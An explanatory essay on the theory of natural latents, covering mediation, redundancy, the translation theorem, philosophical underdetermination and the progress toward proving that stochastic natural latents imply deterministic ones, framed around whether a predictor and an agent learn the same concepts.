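# Natural latents, and whether a model that predicts an environment learns the same concepts as an agent that acts in it

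## The question and the ideas it rests on

A natural latent is a hidden variable that explains everything two parts of the world have in common, and that an observer can work out from either part alone. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves that if a second model makes the same predictions about those two parts, and also explains what they have in common, it must contain the variable in some form, however different the model looks inside. The theorem is about models that predict, and it is much less clear whether a system that also acts must contain the same variables.

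Engineers could train one network only to forecast the next hour of readings from thermometers in every room of an office building. They could train a second network to run the heating by opening and shutting radiator valves, and score it on keeping the rooms comfortable and the fuel bill low. When somebody leaves a window open on the third floor, several thermometer readings fall together, and the forecasting network will predict them better if something inside it represents the open window. The heating network might also represent the window, or it might represent only something like "this room needs more heat", which doesn't distinguish an open window from a broken radiator or a cold north wall.

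Most of the vocabulary for this question fits the building.

| Term | Meaning | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| Observable | A variable whose value someone can measure | The reading in room 12 at noon |
| Latent variable (latent) | A variable inside a model that nobody observes and that serves to explain the observables | Whether the window is open |
| Generative model | A joint probability distribution over observables and latents | A probability for every combination of window states and readings |
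| Ontology | The set of latents in which a system models the world | Windows, radiators, outdoor weather |
| Concept | One latent, or one internal variable of a trained system, that stands for something in the environment | The activity in the network that tracks the window |
| Predictor | A system trained only to forecast observations | The forecasting network |
| Agent | A system trained or built to choose actions that achieve goals | The heating network |
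| Policy | The rule by which an agent maps its history of observations and actions to its next action | "Two falling readings with the valve half open: open it fully" |

Whether a variable is latent depends on the model and its sensors. For example, adding a contact switch to the window makes the window's state observable. A policy is a rule that maps histories to actions. This definition doesn't mention latents, so a policy may or may not contain something that amounts to a model of the building.

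### Measuring information with a coin

The mathematics uses four quantities from information theory, and one example can illustrate them all. A bag holds two bent coins. One lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Somebody draws a coin at random, keeps it hidden, and flips it twice. The latent Λ (capital lambda) is which coin was drawn, and the observables X₁ and X₂ are the results of the two flips.

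**Entropy** is the average uncertainty about a variable:

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

With base-2 logarithms, entropy is measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair choice between two options. Here H(Λ) = 1 bit, since the two coins are equally likely. H(X₁) is also 1 bit, because someone who does not know which coin it is should give heads a probability of one half.

**Conditional entropy** is the uncertainty that remains about one variable, on average, after learning another:

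H(X | Y) = −Σ P(x, y) log₂ P(x | y)

Once you know which coin it is, a flip has only 0.469 bits of uncertainty left. The example is symmetric, so H(Λ | X₁) is also 0.469 bits, and a single flip removes a bit more than half of the uncertainty about the coin. Ten flips reduce that uncertainty to roughly 0.003 bits. The conditional entropy H(X | Y) is zero exactly when Y determines X, which is why Wentworth and Lorell use it to measure how close one variable is to being a function of another.

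**Mutual information** is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

A flip and the coin share 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The two flips share less. The second flip matches the first with probability 0.82, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty, so I(X₁; X₂) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits. The flips share this information only because both depend on the coin, so once Λ is known, the first flip doesn't help predict the second.

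**Kullback-Leibler divergence** (KL divergence) measures how badly one probability distribution stands in for another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

If the hidden coin is the one that favours heads and a gambler treats it as fair, the divergence is 0.531 bits per flip. If the coin is fair and the gambler expects nine heads in ten, the divergence is 0.737 bits, so the order of the two distributions matters. Mutual information is a special case of KL divergence. It is the divergence between the true joint distribution of the two flips and a distribution that treats them as independent, which is again 0.320 bits. Wentworth and Lorell use KL divergence in this way, to measure how far a set of variables is from satisfying an independence condition.

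### Same predictions, different insides

Wentworth and Lorell set up their problem with two modellers, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to everything they can both observe. Suppose they are modelling the two flips. Alice uses the model above, in which a hidden coin is flipped twice. Bob uses a model with no hidden coin, in which the first flip is fair and the second repeats the first with probability 0.82. Both models give probability 0.41 to two heads, 0.41 to two tails and 0.09 to each mixed result. Someone who knew Bob's model and the result of the first flip would still have 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, the hidden coin.

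The gap almost closes with more flips. Alice predicts the eleventh flip from her beliefs about the coin. To match her prediction, Bob has to keep track of the number of heads and tails in some form, and after ten flips that tally leaves only those 0.003 bits of uncertainty. So agreement on predictions sometimes leads to agreement on latents, but not always. We would like to find a condition under which it does.

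The general problem is older than machine learning, and philosophers call it underdetermination. Quine (1975), in *On empirically equivalent systems of the world*, gave a well-known version of the thesis, which says that every scientific theory has a rival that makes all the same predictions, contradicts it, and is not just the same theory in other words. The last condition matters most, and Johannesson (2022), in *Quine’s Underdetermination Thesis*, quotes Quine's own illustration of it. Suppose someone swaps the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout a physical theory. The new text contradicts the old one because it makes claims about "electrons" that the old text denies. But translating those two words back recovers the original theory, so Quine did not count the two as real rivals. He asked whether every theory has a rival that no translation, "however devious", can turn back into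 the original, and he left that question open.

Johannesson shows that many theories have a rival that makes the same predictions but cannot be translated into the original. The result covers any consistent theory whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list and which postulates infinitely many unobservable entities (numbers count). To build the rival, Johannesson renames one of the theory's unobservable kinds, denies that the old kind exists, and adds arithmetic in a new vocabulary, along with a claim that amounts to saying the original theory is consistent. These changes leave every prediction the same, but a consequence of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that the original theory cannot interpret the added part.

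One could fairly call this a little artificial. Johannesson grants that the extra arithmetic is superfluous in an obvious sense, but shows how to build it into the rest of the theory so that it can't simply be cut out. The proof establishes that untranslatable rivals exist, but not that a learner would ever arrive at one.

Physics has less contrived cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes one that Bas van Fraassen made famous, in which Newton's mechanics yields the same predictions whether the whole universe is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. The article also reports Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin's reply that observations may later distinguish two theories that look equivalent today, because new instruments change what people can observe and the background assumptions used to derive predictions also change.

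That reply seems weaker for trained systems than for science as a whole. Engineers fix a network's inputs in advance, and two networks that agree on those inputs can keep agreeing as long as nobody adds a sensor. The reply is still a useful warning that agreement always concerns a particular set of observables. If Alice and Bob could look at the coin itself, only Alice would have a forecast ready.

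Critics of underdetermination also object that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical physics, and they want to see rival theories in other fields before they take the problem seriously. Machine learning can supply these fairly easily. In an example from *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, an essay on the uses of the theorem, Alice models a list of numbers as rolls of one biased die, and Bob models the same list with a large neural network. They would offer about the same odds on any bet about the numbers. Alice's model has a single latent, the bias of the die. Bob's network has messy internals, and someone would have to inspect them to find out whether they represent the bias.

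### The natural abstraction hypothesis

If predictions leave so much open, it is odd that minds understand each other so well. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. Babies could not do this if they had to choose among all conceivable meanings, so nearly all the narrowing must happen before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell add that neural networks seem to contain many structures that people can interpret, and that researchers have had some success grafting and merging separate networks. They take this as ample evidence that convergence is the default, at least to a large extent.

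The evidence is suggestive, but most of it comes from learners that already have a lot in common. Babies have human brains and live among humans, and many of the networks learn from things humans made. A commenter on Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) points out that a network trained on captioned pictures has to learn the categories of English to predict the captions. So there is reason to expect human-like concepts in such a network whether or not the physical world alone would lead a learner to them.

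Wentworth's name for the general idea is the natural abstraction hypothesis. In the wording that *Natural Abstraction*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, takes from his post, it contains three claims:

- The physical world allows short summaries. For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description of the system. McDougall (2021), in *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, gives the example of a gear, which is an enormously complicated object that the rest of the machine "feels" only through its angle of rotation.
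- These summaries are the concepts that humans use.
- Many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries.

These claims are worth separating because one could be false while another is true. It might be possible to summarize the world briefly, and many machines might arrive at the same summaries, while human concepts turned out to be peculiar to humans. Or machines might match human concepts only because they learn from human data. The terminology is also inconsistent. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a review of Wentworth's research programme, uses the name of the whole hypothesis for the convergence claim alone.

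The question about the two networks in the office building concerns a narrow version of the convergence claim. The networks share one environment and differ in what their training rewards. The question can be answered without first settling anything about human concepts.

McDougall, following John Maxwell, distinguishes a stronger and a weaker hypothesis about convergence. The stronger, "unique" hypothesis is that every capable mind ends up with the same set of abstractions. The weaker, "useful" hypothesis is that there is a limited stock of good abstractions, from which different minds may draw different ones. McDougall also stresses that abstractions depend on what a mind already knows. People find Newtonian mechanics more intuitive than quantum mechanics because they have always lived among medium-sized objects. If two systems with very different data had different concepts, that would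 therefore be only weak evidence against convergence. Comparing a predictor and an agent that watch the same thermometers is a cleaner test, although the agent's actions also affect which readings it sees.

The discussion under Wentworth's post has a good argument on each side of whether purposes shape concepts. One commenter holds that concepts are quite specific to tasks, and cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars during the voyage. Some Western anthropologists mistook the third island for an emergency refuge, and the navigators had extreme difficulty with bird's-eye maps. Both groups knew the same kind of ocean and wanted to cross it, but their different tools and methods were enough to make their concepts diverge.

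The opposing argument comes from an earlier comment in the thread, which responds to a different concern that human concepts may depend on evolutionary and cultural history as well as on the things they stand for. The commenter concedes that needs and circumstances clearly affect which abstractions a mind uses, since a tribe on an equatorial island will probably never use the concept of snow. But the commenter adds that natural abstractions are approximately discrete, meaning that none has another arbitrarily close to it. Two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will therefore have the same notion, though one may divide it more finely. The commenter also argues that any given agent is likely to need natural abstractions, because they are the information relevant to many things in many places.

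On this view, the building's heating network may lack the concept of an open window or have a coarser one, but it should not have a slightly distorted version of the predictor's concept. This prediction relies on concepts being discrete, which is a conjecture offered in the thread without proof. Given the navigators, the conjecture isn't obviously true.

The answer matters in practice to people trying to understand what agents are doing. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* argues that the valuable part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, is matching things inside a network with things in the world, and that reducing the network to a simpler circuit is easier and less valuable. The same matching comes up when describing goals. People cared about friends and trees long before anyone had heard of quantum fields, so a description of what they want has to use their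 own concepts. If artificial agents are similar in this respect, nobody can say what such an agent wants without knowing the concepts it uses to model the world.

An agent's internal variables can be hard to interpret because they may mix how things are with what to do about them. Researchers can study a predictor apart from any goal. If the two share their concepts, researchers could reasonably work out what each variable stands for in the predictor and then look for its counterpart in the agent. Otherwise, this procedure could go wrong without anyone noticing. For example, an engineer might conclude that a variable in a network that controls heating represents an open window, when the network has only ever represented a cold room.

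## Natural latents and the translation theorem

An engineer who reads an agent's variables with the help of a predictor needs some assurance that the predictor's concepts have counterparts in the agent. Wentworth and Lorell work on the simpler case of two predictors. They look for a condition that Alice can check in her own model and that guarantees Bob has a counterpart to her latent, whatever the rest of Bob's model looks like. They assume three things about the pair:

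- Alice and Bob divide what they observe into the same two parts, X₁ and X₂.
- They give the same probability to every combination of values of X₁ and X₂. This is agreement on observables.
- Each of them has a latent that, according to their own model, accounts for everything connecting the two parts.

The parts might be temperature readings in two rooms, or the first and second halves of a series of coin flips. They are usually separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require it. Alice and Bob can disagree about anything outside X₁ and X₂.

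### Mediation and redundancy

A latent Λ satisfies **mediation** if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ)

Someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Λ therefore contains all the information the two parts share, and possibly a lot of other information.

Real models rarely meet the condition exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell measure the shortfall with KL divergence. With two observables, this is the same as the information that the parts still share, on average, after somebody learns Λ:

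mediation error = I(X₁; X₂ | Λ)

A latent Λ′ satisfies **redundancy** if each part is enough to determine it, so that there are functions f₁ and f₂ with

Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle in a photograph, which you can work out from any one of many small patches of the picture. The error is the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains after seeing the less informative part:

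redundancy error = the larger of H(Λ′ | X₁) and H(Λ′ | X₂)

Roughly speaking, a latent fails mediation when it contains too little information and fails redundancy when it contains too much. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* shows this with two extreme cases. The first is a latent that always has the same value. It can be determined from either part, but it explains none of what the parts share. The second is a latent with a different value for every combination of X₁ and X₂. It mediates perfectly because it records everything about both parts, but it can't be fully determined from either part alone.

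We can calculate values for both extremes and for two latents in between using the two flips of a bent coin, whose hidden bias makes it land heads either 90% or 10% of the time.

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.320 | 0 |
| Which coin it is | 0 | 0.469 |
| The result of the first flip | 0 | 0.680 |
| The results of both flips | 0 | 0.680 |

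None of these comes close to satisfying both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell give two flips of a coin of unknown bias as a case where no latent satisfies both, even approximately. The bias explains why the flips tend to agree, but one flip isn't enough data to find the bias.

The same failures occur in physical systems, such as two separate chunks of a gas at equilibrium, each much smaller than the container but still holding a vast number of molecules. A variable that records only whether the gas is above 50°C is redundant, because you can determine it from either chunk. It doesn't mediate, because a precise temperature measured in one chunk still helps to predict the other. The position and velocity of every molecule in one chunk do mediate, but you couldn't recover them from the other chunk.

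### Latents that meet both conditions

A **natural latent** satisfies both mediation and redundancy over the same observables. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a field of sunflowers and tulips, where the observables are each plant's height and colour. Height and colour are strongly correlated across the field because the sunflowers are tall and yellow and the tulips are short and red. They are uncorrelated within each species, so species mediates between them. Species is also redundant because you can tell it from height alone or colour alone.

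The bent coin becomes a good example once there are enough flips. Let X₁ be ten flips of the hidden coin and X₂ another ten flips of the same coin. The coin's identity still mediates exactly, and the redundancy error is only 0.003 bits, which is the uncertainty about the coin that remains after ten flips.

The natural latent for the gas is temperature, at least if the gas is ideal and in a fixed container. Any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, which makes the temperature approximately redundant. Chaotic motion of the molecules scrambles everything else, so once you know the temperature, you can infer almost nothing about the details of one chunk from the details of another. Wentworth and Lorell add that the chunks must not be too close together. Molecules on either side of a shared boundary have just collided with one another, which creates correlations that temperature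 doesn't account for.

Their other standard example is a die of unknown bias rolled 1,000 times. The rolls are independent given the bias. A single roll doesn't reveal the bias, so it is not redundant if each roll counts as a separate observable. But if X₁ is the first 500 rolls and X₂ the last 500, either half gives a decent estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell also consider keeping the rolls separate and requiring only that any 999 of them give about the same estimate. But the error bounds they prove then grow with the number of observables, so they prefer to group the rolls into two large parts.

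The parts can also be states of the same system at different times. Suppose a system eventually loses nearly all information about its starting state except for one conserved quantity, such as the energy of an isolated gas. That quantity should then be an approximate natural latent between the starting state and a much later one.

The open window in the office building affects the readings in two neighbouring rooms. The weather outside affects both rooms too, so their readings would still share information even if we knew the window was open. A latent made up of the window and the outdoor temperature might mediate between the rooms, but it would be redundant only if each room's readings alone were enough to tell an open window from a cold day. A sensible concept can therefore fail to be a natural latent by itself and still be part of one.

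### Why a mediator determines every redundant variable

The central result is that, for any two latents Λ and Λ′ over the same observables, if Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund" and suggest imagining Λ as a pipe between X₁ and X₂. Information can be present at both ends only by passing through the pipe, so anything you can read off from both ends must also be in the pipe.

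The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of Λ, mediation makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. But redundancy means that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal. Two independent variables can always be equal only if both are constant, so Λ′ has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

With errors, the theorem becomes an inequality:

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂)

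The right-hand side is at most the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of Λ′. The proof takes three steps:

1. Divide the uncertainty about Λ′ into the part that X₁ would remove and the part that would remain: H(Λ′ | Λ) = I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | Λ, X₁). Extra knowledge never raises entropy on average, so the last term is at most H(Λ′ | X₁).
2. Bound the other term by bringing in X₂. Λ′ and X₂ together tell us at least as much about X₁ as Λ′ does alone, so I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ) ≤ I(Λ′, X₂; X₁ | Λ). The chain rule for mutual information splits the right-hand side into I(X₂; X₁ | Λ) + I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂).
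3. A variable can't share more information than it contains, so I(Λ′; X₁ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | Λ, X₂) ≤ H(Λ′ | X₂). Adding up the three bounds gives the inequality.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the same thing with diagrams, in which arrows between variables show how a joint distribution factorises. They use what they call the dangly bit lemma. If X determines Y to within ε bits, you can attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram that contains X, and this adds at most ε bits of error. They start from the diagram for mediation, with arrows from Λ to X₁ and X₂, and attach a copy of Λ′ to each observable. They then remove the observables, which leaves arrows from Λ to two copies of Λ′. The error of this diagram is exactly H(Λ′ | Λ). *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* presents an earlier version of this argument, and notes that the mathematics becomes much shorter when latents have to be (approximately)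 functions of the observables. A looser version of the theory lets latents contain some randomness of their own.

Three corollaries follow for a natural latent:

- **It is the smallest mediator.** A natural latent is redundant, so every other mediator determines it. Any latent that explains everything the two parts share contains at least as much information as the natural latent.
- **It is the largest redundant variable.** A natural latent mediates, so it determines every other redundant variable. In the gas, temperature settles whether the gas is above 50°C, and it also settles any other question that each chunk could answer by itself.
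- **It is unique up to relabelling.** If there are two natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other. For example, one physicist might use temperature and another the average energy per molecule. In an ideal gas, you can compute either from the other.

These corollaries still hold approximately when the errors are small. If one natural latent has redundancy error r and another has mediation error m, the uncertainty about the first given the second is at most m + 2r. Swapping their roles gives the bound in the other direction.

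### The translation theorem

Wentworth and Lorell call their main result "Guaranteed Translatability". Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables X₁ and X₂, and each has a latent that mediates between them. Then Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, if and only if her latent is natural.

The "if" half is the first corollary. Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, so his determines hers. The proof also shows how to translate in the exact case. Given a value of Bob's latent, one can pick any X₁ that his model allows for that value and apply Alice's function f₁. Every allowed X₁ gives the same answer. The two models must agree on observables because the equality f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) is guaranteed only under Alice's model, and it applies to Bob's latent only if his model gives the observables the same probabilities. The error terms cover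 imperfect mediation and redundancy but not imperfect agreement, which is harder to handle.

To prove the "only if" half, we need mediators that Bob could use as his latent and that rule out any latent of Alice's that isn't natural. Wentworth and Lorell use X₁ and X₂ themselves. Once you know X₁, looking at it again can't tell you anything more about X₂, so X₁ mediates between X₁ and X₂. The same is true of X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every mediator, it must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the definition of redundancy. Her latent mediates by assumption, so it is natural.

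Bob's original model of the two flips has no hidden coin, but it works this way too, because the first flip serves as a latent. The first flip leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about Alice's coin, which is the redundancy error of her latent.

This also bounds how badly translation could go when Alice's latent is only approximately redundant. Suppose Bob's latent mediates exactly. In the worst case, the uncertainty about Alice's latent given his is at least her redundancy error, because he could have chosen the less informative observable as his latent, and at most twice that error.

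The theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates, although translation into every mediator only requires the latent to be redundant. Mediation ensures that the latent is worth translating, because it then contains everything the two parts share. Without this assumption, Alice's "latent" could be the number 7, which Bob's model, like any other, would determine perfectly.

The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible Bob, which limits what it shows about any particular Bob's concepts. If Alice's latent isn't natural, a particular Bob may still have it, for example because he built his model the same way she did.

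The other limit, which follows directly from the proof, seems more important to me for anyone hoping to find Alice's concept inside Bob's model. Bob can satisfy the theorem by memorising X₁. His latent then determines Alice's, but translating it means redoing all of Alice's inference from the raw data. The theorem therefore guarantees that Bob's model contains the information, but not that the model stores it in a separate variable or that the translation is easy to compute. A reader's review of the earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell raises a version of this problem. A system with plenty of computing power might replace the concept of a tree with a complete catalogue of types of tree. The reviewer thinks this is fine for communication, since the catalogue still contains the information. It is worse for interpretability, since nobody will find "tree" stored in an accessible form.

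### A worked example with 2,000 coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the error terms with Carol, who has a coin of unknown bias and treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

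The bias mediates exactly. The median is approximately redundant, because the two batches nearly always have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. Wentworth and Lorell compute the redundancy error by going through every possible number of heads in the second batch, from 0 to 1,000, which are all equally likely under Carol's prior. For each number, they compute the probability that the first batch had a majority of heads, and from that the remaining uncertainty about the median. The average uncertainty is 0.058 bits.

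A rough estimate gives nearly the same answer. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 1/√1,000, or 0.03. The majority is therefore uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time. In those cases the uncertainty is close to one bit, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

The theorem then implies that the bias determines the median to within 0 + 2 × 0.058 bits, or about 0.12 bits. Carol can get a tighter bound by keeping the two redundancy terms separate. She computed the median from the first batch, so H(Λ′ | X₁) is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. Calculating H(Λ′ | Λ) directly gives about 0.041 bits, which is close to the tighter bound.

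The median is not a natural latent, though. Carol's two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and the median accounts for less than one bit. If she knows only that most flips in the first batch were heads, she can't tell whether the coin lands heads 55% or 95% of the time. She could try a finer summary of the first batch. The table shows the results of recording which of ten equal intervals the proportion of heads fell into, or the exact number of heads.

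| Latent computed from the first batch | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which side won | 2.9 | 0.06 |
| Which tenth of the range from 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 0.44 |
| Exact number of heads | 0 | 6.1 |

The finer summaries explain more of what the batches share, but they are harder to reproduce from the second batch. So the claim that a coin's or die's bias is a natural latent needs a qualification, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* provides with the phrase "to reasonable precision".

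Longer batches don't remove the trade-off. Each time Carol doubles the length of both batches, they share about half a bit more information, because together they determine the bias more precisely. She then needs finer intervals to capture that information, and the boundaries between intervals create new doubtful cases. Even at the best width, the two errors add up to a little over one bit. The errors do become small relative to the total information. For example, a chunk of gas with 10²⁰ molecules fixes the temperature to roughly one part in ten billion, which is over 30 bits, so an error of a bit or so hardly matters. The bent coin doesn't have this problem because there are only two coins to tell apart, and more flips bring the redundancy error towards zero without creating any mediation error.

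The exact number of heads in *both* batches together would be a particularly bad choice, because anyone who knows the total and the first batch can find the number of heads in the second by subtraction. Learning the total raises the information that Carol's batches share from about 3.9 bits to about 5.1, even though the total looks like an even better estimate of the bias. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point about a die, where anyone who knows the overall frequencies and every roll but one can work out the missing roll. They say that the subtlest mistakes in using natural latents tend to come from this sort of fine detail.

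### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent, as the two coin flips showed. By Wentworth and Lorell's test, an exact natural latent exists if and only if there is some deterministic constraint between X₁ and X₂, f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, and the observables are independent given the shared value of f₁ and f₂. These two requirements come from redundancy and mediation, respectively.

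*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* illustrates this with a grid. X₁ and X₂ each have ten possible values, and either both are between 1 and 5 or both are between 6 and 10. The possible combinations form two square blocks on the grid, and all of them are equally likely. The natural latent is which block the pair falls in. Either value reveals the block, and once you know the block, neither value helps you guess the other. The block is exactly the one bit of information that the two variables share.

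For any such grid, we can check mechanically for an exact natural latent. We first link each value of X₁ to every value of X₂ that can occur with it, which divides the values into connected groups. A redundant variable must be the same at both ends of every link, so it can't vary within a group. The group label is therefore the largest redundant variable. It is the natural latent if X₁ and X₂ are independent within every group, and otherwise no exact natural latent exists.

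Two observables that share any information can have an exact natural latent only if some combinations of their values are impossible. If every value of X₁ can occur with every value of X₂, the procedure produces only one group, and its label is a constant. A constant mediates only if X₁ and X₂ are independent. In the discussion under their earlier post, Wentworth and Lorell explain this with the gas. If one chunk gives an estimate of 10°C, the probability that another gives 20°C has to be approximately zero.

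Real measurements rarely rule anything out. Suppose a faulty sensor puts X₂ in the wrong block of the grid once in a million times. Every combination of values is then possible, so the exact natural latent no longer exists. But the block that X₁ falls in still mediates exactly, and its redundancy error is only about 0.00002 bits, which is negligible in practice. This is why Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate and work so much on error bounds.

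Whether a natural latent exists also depends on how we divide the world into observables. A commenter on the same post imagines an office that gets three boxes of donuts every day. All three have the same ratio of big donuts to small ones, but only the first two have the same ratio of vanilla to chocolate. The commenter asks whether the extra link between the first two boxes means no natural latent exists across all three. Another reader suggests treating size and flavour as separate observables, so that the ratio of sizes could be a natural latent across the three boxes.

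That seems sensible for donuts, but the reader who proposed it points out that almost everything in the world is slightly correlated with everything else. With enough freedom to split up the observables, one could find some "natural latent" across tyres, trees, hydrogen atoms, wallpaper and philosophy papers, and a good theory of abstraction shouldn't find one there. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't settle which divisions are reasonable, because it assumes the two modellers already agree on one.

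## How far the theorem survives approximation

The inequality behind the translation theorem has error terms for a latent that mediates imperfectly or that one part of the data doesn't quite determine. Real models can violate the theorem's assumptions in other ways, some of them harder to fix. Wentworth and Lorell have worked most on one of these, noise in the latent itself.

### Noisy latents

Carol's coin, for example, has a bias between 0 and 1 with infinitely many digits, and 1,000 flips reveal only the first one or two. The uncertainty about the rest is infinite, so the bias fails the redundancy condition badly. That seems like the wrong result, because the later digits have almost no effect on the flips.

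Wentworth and Lorell also have a looser definition that ignores this kind of noise. A **stochastic natural latent** mediates as before, but its redundancy errors are

I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) and I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)

These are small if someone who has seen one part learns almost nothing more about the latent from the other. The natural latents discussed so far, which each part must determine, are **deterministic natural latents**. One identity connects the two definitions:

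H(Λ | X₁) = I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₁, X₂)

The last term is whatever remains unknown after seeing all the data. Only the deterministic definition requires it to be small, so every deterministic natural latent is also a stochastic one. The reverse is not true, because Carol's bias meets only the stochastic definition. A second batch of 1,000 flips adds half a bit to what the first batch reveals about the bias, so its three stochastic errors total only one bit.

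The translation theorem doesn't cover noise in a latent. Suppose Alice takes the block label from the grid example and appends the result of a private coin flip. Her latent still mediates exactly and its stochastic errors are all zero, but Bob's latent doesn't determine the flip. Alice can fix this by deleting the flip and keeping the label. Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that, more generally, whenever a stochastic natural latent exists to within some error, a deterministic one exists to within a comparable error. If so, the theorem would apply to noisy concepts once their noise is removed.

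### A failed proof and its replacement

Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof in April 2025. The obvious approach is rounding, for example by keeping only the first few binary digits of a coin's bias. Rounding involves the same trade-off as Carol's intervals, and nobody could show that a good cutoff always exists.

That August they closed the bounty because they thought they had solved the problem themselves. Their proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, changes a stochastic latent in three steps:

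1. Throw away the latent's value and draw a new one using only X₂. X₁ then has nothing to add to X₂ about the new value, so one redundancy error is exactly zero. An earlier lemma of theirs implied that the other errors would stay within a constant factor.
2. Improve the new latent until no error can fall without another one rising.
3. Merge some of its values. At such an optimum, any two values that can occur with the same X₂ turn out to imply the same distribution over X₂, so merging them costs nothing. X₂ then determines the merged latent.

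A reader of the proof suggested an example in which the temperature of a bathroom affects whether the mirror fogs up and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know whether the mirror is foggy, checking for goose pimples adds almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, but you still don't know the temperature exactly. The merged latent would be roughly whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror. Another reader noticed that this works only if the mirror and your skin react to about the same range of temperatures.

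Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen spent about 20 hours working through the proof to improve its bound before finding that the lemma behind the first step was false. The lemma's proof scaled down most of the probabilities and then used an approximation to KL divergence that holds only when two distributions are nearly proportional. Scaling both distributions down at the same rate doesn't make them any closer to proportional. Harwood and Gillen built a distribution in which redrawing the latent multiplied the larger redundancy error by more than ten, and with Lorell's help they found others in which the factor had no upper limit. Wentworth and Lorell had seen similar cases in their own numerical tests and attributed them to rounding.

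The counterexamples refuted the lemma but not the conjecture. In January 2026 Alfred and Jeremy, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, reported a numerical search for a counterexample to the conjecture. They compared the lowest total error of any stochastic latent with the lowest total error of any deterministic one. For two binary observables, the deterministic error in the search was at most about 1.82 times the stochastic error. For observables with three values each, the figure was about 1.79.

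A bent coin shows how such a gap arises. Suppose a hidden coin lands heads either 94% or 6% of the time, and somebody flips it twice. The two flips match 89% of the time and share about half a bit of information. As a stochastic latent, the coin's identity has a total error of 0.36 bits. No function of the flips has a total error below about 0.5 bits. A constant doesn't capture the half bit that the flips share, and a copy of the first flip leaves about half a bit of uncertainty for someone who sees only the second.

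A constant or a copy of one observable can serve as a latent for any pair of observables, so the better of the two always gives an upper limit on the deterministic error. Alfred and Jeremy hoped to finish the proof by showing that stochastic latents can't do much better than that limit. A commenter pointed out that this isn't true in general. Suppose two strings of 2,000 random bits share their first 1,000 bits and are otherwise independent. The shared half is a natural latent with no error, while a constant and a copy each have an error of 1,000 bits.

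Lorell announced a new proof in August 2026, after about a month of getting language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The theorem is that for any joint distribution over finite X₁ and X₂, some function Γ of the pair satisfies

I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C × [I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) + I(Λ; X₁ | X₂)]

for every latent Λ, with the same constant C for all distributions. The first version had C = 1,771. Contributors have since lowered it to 698 and then to 96, and one of them has found that C can't be smaller than about 1.95.

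Lorell has not written the argument out in prose, so it is hard to say what the idea behind it is. One of the shortened versions uses maximal correlation, the strongest correlation between any function of X₁ and any function of X₂. There is still fair reason to trust the proof, because another researcher had independently written the conjecture in Lean before the announcement, and Lorell's proof, with a little extra code, proves that version too. The theorem establishes that Γ exists but does not give a method for finding it.

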